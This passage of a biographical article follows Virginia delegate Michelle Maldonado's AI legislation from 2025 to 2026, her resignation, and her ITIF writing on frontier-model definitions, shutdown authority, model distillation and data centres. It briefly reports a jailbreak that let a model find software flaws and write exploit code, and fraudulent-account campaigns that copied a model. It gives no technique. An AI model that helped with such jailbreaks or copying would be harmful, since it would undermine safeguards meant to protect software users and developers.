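Maldonado said she was disappointed and that the bill "would have ensured" that nobody could use AI to discriminate in housing, health care and other areas. That overstated the bill, which required reasonable care against discrimination but did not ban it. Consumer groups had asked for a ban for that reason. EPIC said in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that it was pleased with the veto and wanted to work on a stronger bill. Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025) reported that Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports likewise said lawmakers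 should be "setting their sights higher".

The veto also set back the multistate working group's plan. More than a dozen other states had similar bills before their legislatures, but those in Georgia, Hawaii, Maryland, New Mexico and Vermont had already failed or looked likely to. In Texas, a Republican sponsor had just dropped his version based on Colorado's law. Maldonado had expected the veto. A week earlier, she had told the public radio program *1A* that "we will try again", and once more gave social media as her reason.

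### Her other AI bills in 2025

A committee draft of HB 2121 would have created a Digital Content Authenticity and Transparency Act with civil penalties (Virginia General Assembly, *Virginia House Bill HB2121*, 2025). The bill concerned content provenance, which is information showing where digital content came from and whether AI made or altered it. HB 2250 dealt with the data that companies use to train AI systems. Neither bill passed. HB 2094 would have required developers to make AI-generated content detectable, but only for high-risk systems, so it would not have applied to an ordinary image generator.

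Youngkin signed HB 2124, a bill on synthetic digital content such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people), on the same day he vetoed HB 2094. HB 2124 extended the state's defamation laws to such content and made using it to commit fraud a separate Class 1 misdemeanour, the most serious class of misdemeanour in Virginia. A person shown in the content could sue whoever had used it to commit fraud.

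However, the bill had a reenactment clause, so its main provisions would take effect only if the 2026 session passed them again, according to the official summary carried by Plural, a legislative tracking site. Only an instruction to the attorney general to set up a work group took effect without that step. Some accounts missed this. The law firm Morrison Foerster, for example, lists the measure as a law that "expands" the defamation provisions.

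Maldonado joined the work group, along with prosecutors, state police and technology experts. It met three times and supported the general aim, but had serious doubts about the new offence, according to the Virginia Office of the Attorney General's *Synthetic Digital Content Workgroup Report per Chapter 407 Enactment Clause 2* (2026). Many of the frauds the offence would cover were already felonies, so adding a misdemeanour charge would rarely change the sentence. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the content was synthetic, almost certainly with expert witnesses, though they could convict the defendant of fraud without that proof. The group suggested making the offence more serious or treating synthetic content as grounds for a longer sentence for existing fraud offences.

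The attorney general sent that report to legislators on 13 January 2026, and their session ended on 14 March. It is unclear whether they reenacted the main provisions of HB 2124. If they did not, the new offence and the right to sue never took effect, and the bill's only practical result was the work group.

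## The 2026 session, resignation and work at ITIF

Democrats, who already controlled both chambers of the General Assembly, won the governorship in November 2025, so Maldonado's bills would no longer face a Republican veto. In an interview with the employment law firm Fisher Phillips (2025) that month, she said she planned to file about a dozen technology bills, three bills on chatbots and one on the use of personal data to train AI. She said she would begin with disclosure and transparency because federal threats to block state AI laws had changed what states could attempt.

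She also planned a version of HB 2094 limited to health care, but it is unclear whether she filed it. Two detailed accounts of the session, VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) and a Cardinal News article (2026), do not mention such a bill. Her HB 668, on AI in mental health care, was much narrower than the bill she had described.

Maldonado told Fisher Phillips that "we have to be careful" about letting people sue companies. The last time Democrats controlled the state government, she said, they passed a lot of legislation quickly and then lost power. She thought lawsuits might be appropriate where minors used companion chatbots. She admitted that industry had too few people with the skills to audit AI systems, and said government and companies would have to build that capacity together.

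### Her 2026 bills

HB 635, the Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Act, covered companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with the user. The version Maldonado filed on 13 January would have barred companies from offering one in Virginia unless it was "incapable" of certain actions, according to VPAP's *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Act; established, prohibited practices, penalties* (2026). She told a House subcommittee on 4 February that the bill targeted chatbots capable of encouraging secrecy, isolation, emotional dependency and self-harm in minors. That account comes from Citizen Portal's *Virginia subcommittee carries bill on companion chatbots and minors after emotional testimony* (2026), an AI-written summary that gets her first name wrong, so its details may be unreliable.

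"Incapable" is a very demanding standard. A company can train a chatbot not to encourage self-harm and measure how often it fails, but it can't show that the chatbot will never do so. Read literally, the filed version could have taken most companion chatbots off the market in Virginia. The bill's other requirements were easier to meet:

- a permanent notice telling users of all ages that the chatbot was not human, with pop-up reminders at set intervals
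- a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts or self-harm, for example by directing the user to the 988 crisis line
- no training of AI models on what a minor had typed without a parent's consent

Violations would have fallen under the state's consumer protection law. Unlike HB 2094, the bill would also have given parents a limited right to sue, which Maldonado defended as a remedy for cases where the attorney general declined to act. A speaker for the Northern Virginia Technology Council objected to that right and to the bill's definitions, which he thought would lead companies to restrict more than the law required. A representative of a parents' coalition described a boy who died by suicide six months after he began talking to chatbots.

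The full technology committee held the bill over to 2027 on the subcommittee's recommendation and asked JCOTS to study it. A similar bill from a Republican senator, Tara Durant, passed the Senate 39–1 on 17 February. The same House committee held that bill over on 2 March, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026) for that day. Maldonado sat on the committee, and her party controlled it.

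HB 638 would have regulated data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal information) and set civil penalties for violations. A subcommittee recommended continuing it, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' agenda for 9 February, but it is unclear what the full committee decided. HB 668, on AI in mental health care, did not become law either. VPM News lists rules for AI in therapy among the proposals that failed to advance. The Senate passed the related Senate bill 39–0, but the House committee continued it.

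HB 669, which got further, would have barred chatbots from giving advice that only a licensed professional may give, in fields including medicine, law, engineering and teaching. Anyone injured as a result could have sued the chatbot's owner or operator within two years for damages and legal fees. This right to sue was broader than the one for minors that she had suggested in November. The technology committee approved a rewritten version 20–1 with one abstention, but an Appropriations subcommittee set it aside 5–0 two days later and it did not advance, according to VPAP's *Impersonation of certain licensed professionals by chatbot; definitions, notice, civil liability* (2026).

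### The executive order and the broadband money

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered "onerous". He directed the attorney general to create a task force that could sue states, and the Commerce Department to identify laws to challenge, such as those requiring AI models to alter "truthful outputs". The order also put at risk states' money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet access.

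Virginia's total BEAD allocation was close to $1.5 billion, according to VPM News. The order threatened the state's "non-deployment" funds, the part of that money left after paying for internet connections. Cardinal News put these funds at more than $800 million, which Virginia could spend on tasks such as extending mobile coverage.

Hayes, the technology committee's chair, set three tests for AI bills. A bill could not:

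- conflict with Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act
- have a significant cost to the state unless the budget provided for it
- put the BEAD money at risk

Maldonado doubted that the order was constitutional. At first she thought HB 635 was probably safe, because the order allowed states to regulate child safety. She told the subcommittee that her rewritten version was designed to fit the order's exceptions. Then the White House warned Utah, a Republican state, about an AI bill that also concerned child safety. She blamed the "chilling effect of the AI executive order on state actions" and called the administration's conduct unfair. But she defended the House's caution, telling VPM News that it was taking "a practical approach" to a federal government that might target Virginia.

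Hayes also wanted to wait because he thought many of the bills were premature and not "sound structurally in terms of technology". He said it was "not always the greatest thing to be first". His own AI bills did not meet his standards either.

The committee had continued a bill on insurers' use of AI from Saddam Salim, a Democratic senator. Salim said in February that the concerns about federal funding were real, but after the session he told Cardinal News that the order was a "smoke screen" for lawmakers who were moving too slowly. He did not believe the bills would have cost Virginia the money, and said the attorney general could have sued if they had.

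Salim was probably too quick to dismiss the risk, since $800 million is a lot to stake on winning a lawsuit. But he had a point about the delay, because the order does not explain everything. HB 669 cleared Hayes's committee almost unanimously, then failed in the committee that handles state spending. Cost is therefore a more likely cause of that bill's failure than broadband, although the legislative record gives no reason. The AI measures that passed unanimously were also modest. They included a safety advisory board, state programs against AI fraud and a study of AI policies at public universities. Cardinal News does not describe any of them as placing duties on AI companies.

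### Resignation

Maldonado submitted her resignation on 4 May 2026 and announced it the next day, according to Potomac Local's *Manassas Delegate Michelle Maldonado Resigns from Virginia House* (2026). It took effect on 31 May, about five months into her third term. She told Dogwood, in *Virginia delegate resigning for tech policy job; special election coming*, that both her parents were seriously ill and she needed a full-time income to support them. She had struggled to find an employer who would let her remain a delegate. She said that leaving early was her biggest regret, and that legislators' low pay had forced her to leave and was making it hard for others to stay.

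When Dogwood asked what she was proudest of, she named her staff and laws on financial scams, cryptocurrency fraud and toxic metals in baby food, but no AI bill.

### Joining ITIF

When Maldonado joined ITIF in June, its president, Daniel Castro, said that her "firsthand work" on technology policy in Virginia would strengthen its advice to lawmakers, according to ITIF. The foundation calls itself independent, nonprofit and nonpartisan, including in *Comments of ITIF* (Balbontin and Nagrath, 2026), a filing to US trade officials.

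Castro described two possible coalitions in *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), published by the Center for Data Innovation, ITIF's data policy centre. One would unite progressive Democrats with populist Republicans who want to curb technology companies and slow AI development. The other would bring together "pragmatic" members of both parties to speed up adoption and strengthen American leadership. His wording makes it fairly clear that he prefers the second. The year before she joined ITIF, Maldonado signed a letter defending state AI laws, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues' *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*.

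ITIF's author page *Publications* lists eight pieces under her name from 9 June to 5 November 2026. She was the sole author of at least five: two on model distillation and one each on shutdown orders, frontier models and data centres. Another is a formal filing to the European Commission, so it is better read as ITIF's position than as her own.

### How to define a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and several laws give their developers extra safety duties. Most of these laws identify the models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but lets its developer argue otherwise.

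Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that these fixed numbers have no strong technical basis. No model on the market had reached 10^26 when the Biden administration first used the threshold in 2023. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A rule meant for a handful of models would then cover many that are no longer exceptional.

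The threshold can also miss dangerous models and subject equally capable models to different rules. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training, and they can derive a small model from a large one at a fraction of the cost. Reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a limit on training compute does not count.

Maldonado wanted Congress to have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, in consultation with industry. This would track the risk better, but she did not discuss one advantage of a compute threshold, which is that a company can estimate its training compute before it starts, whereas it can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. A capability test would also need rules on who runs it and how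 hard the testers must try. Her worry about covering too many models is weaker than it looks from the number of models alone. As she noted, California applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and two hundred models might come from a much smaller number of such companies.

The article also criticised the definition in the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that uses the same 10^26 threshold. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft for comment in June. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that it would stop states from passing laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development", such as mandatory tests before release, but would let them regulate how people use AI. ITIF's list of her publications has no separate piece on the draft, and the article criticising its definition doesn't say whether Congress should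 block state laws.

Maldonado similarly distinguished between building AI and using it. She wrote that frontier AI laws should deal with catastrophic risks, while other laws, such as Colorado's, deal with discrimination and misuse of data. Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, a state could probably still have imposed HB 2094's duties on deployers, but the bill's duties on developers might have been open to challenge.

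### When the government may shut down a model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. The government had learned of a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards) that would let Fable 5 find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Mythos 5 returned only for approved American institutions.

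In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026), Maldonado accepted that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but objected that nobody outside the negotiations knew what had triggered this order or what had ended it. The government gave its evidence verbally, and public accounts conflicted over whether Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. She expected businesses to hesitate before relying on American models, and foreign customers to turn to Chinese open-weight models, which are free for anyone to download and which American officials cannot switch off.

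She proposed a process borrowed from software security. Officials would tell the company about the flaw in confidence and set a deadline for repairing it. If that failed, they would first restrict the dangerous behaviour or limit access to certain users. The company would get written notice and a chance to appeal. A global shutdown would be the last resort unless there was a credible risk of catastrophe. She also wanted a standard scale for the severity of jailbreaks, like the one for ordinary software flaws, so that "severe risk" would mean the same thing to everyone.

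The Atlantic Council's account supports her complaint about missing rules. To end the dispute, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Those promises bind only Anthropic, and other companies can learn little from them about how to avoid a similar order.

Her proposal is less convincing on emergencies, because she did not say what evidence would establish a credible risk of catastrophe or who would judge it. She also wanted the government to show, before restricting a closed American model, that open or foreign models did not already offer the same capability. That would prevent pointless bans, but such comparisons take time, and a company would have an incentive to claim that its rivals' models were just as dangerous.

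She asked Congress to write into law a 2 June 2026 executive order on AI and security. This is probably the order that LawAI, a legal research group, describes as setting up a voluntary program to test models' hacking abilities before release. If so, making it law would not by itself settle when the government can switch a model off.

### Distillation and model theft

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher", which gives the student much of the teacher's ability at far lower cost. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Maldonado wrote two articles about "adversarial" distillation, in which someone copies a competitor's model without permission. The first, *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* (2026), begins with Anthropic's report that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had exchanged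 16 million messages with Claude. She warned that copying could erase American companies' lead, help the Chinese military and produce models without the original's safeguards.

She thought existing law would do little against a campaign backed by a foreign state. Prosecutors can rarely reach people in China, and a company suing for theft of trade secrets would struggle because a model's answers are not themselves secret.

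The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act 43–0, as the think tank IAPS noted in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The bill would use sanctions and export controls against foreign groups that copy American models. In July, Maldonado's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (2026) supported it on the condition that Congress made four changes:

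- define the offence by fraud and systematic copying, without relying on breaches of a company's terms of service
- publish a summary of the evidence against any organisation on the bill's public list of attackers
- protect open-source development, academic research and security testing
- explain how the rules apply to the government's own AI development

The first change matters most. Companies write their own terms of service and can change them at any time, so the original wording would have let them influence who faced federal sanctions. The second change addresses a weakness in her first article, which relied on Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts in June to show how serious the problem was. In July she warned that the list would probably depend on what AI companies reported, without independent checks.

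### Data centres, labour statistics and copyright

In October, Maldonado returned to state policy with the Center for Data Innovation's *Establish a Common Framework for Evaluating Data-Center Projects* (2026). She wanted each legislature to have a state agency assess any large data centre that sought public incentives or discretionary approval. The agency would publish its findings before officials committed money. It would count temporary construction jobs separately from permanent ones and include the tax revenue the state gave up. Developers would pay an appropriate share of the cost of new power lines and generation, so that households did not pay it through their bills.

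She wanted to avoid a "patchwork of state requirements", so states would share a method but could still reach different decisions. Her plan would help residents of places such as northern Virginia, where data centres are a major local issue, see what a project costs them. The plan's weak point is that data centre operators would help design the method and supply much of the information. She left disclosure rules to public agencies but did not say who would check the developers' figures.

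In her November piece, she called for better federal statistics on how AI affects jobs, wages and the tasks people do. She wanted agencies to link data on companies' AI adoption to what happens to their workers, and to make more use of private data. In *Getting AI's Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data*, published in August, her colleague Kertai (2026) had also called for better surveys and opposed new reporting requirements for businesses.

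Her first two pieces at ITIF were about copyright. One discussed a lawsuit in which CNN accused the AI search company Perplexity of reproducing its journalism almost word for word. The piece recommended targeted enforcement over sweeping restrictions on AI. The other, the filing to the European Commission, argued that regulators should not restrict beneficial uses of AI to prevent harms "that existing law already addresses". Thierer and Youngkin had made much the same argument against HB 2094.
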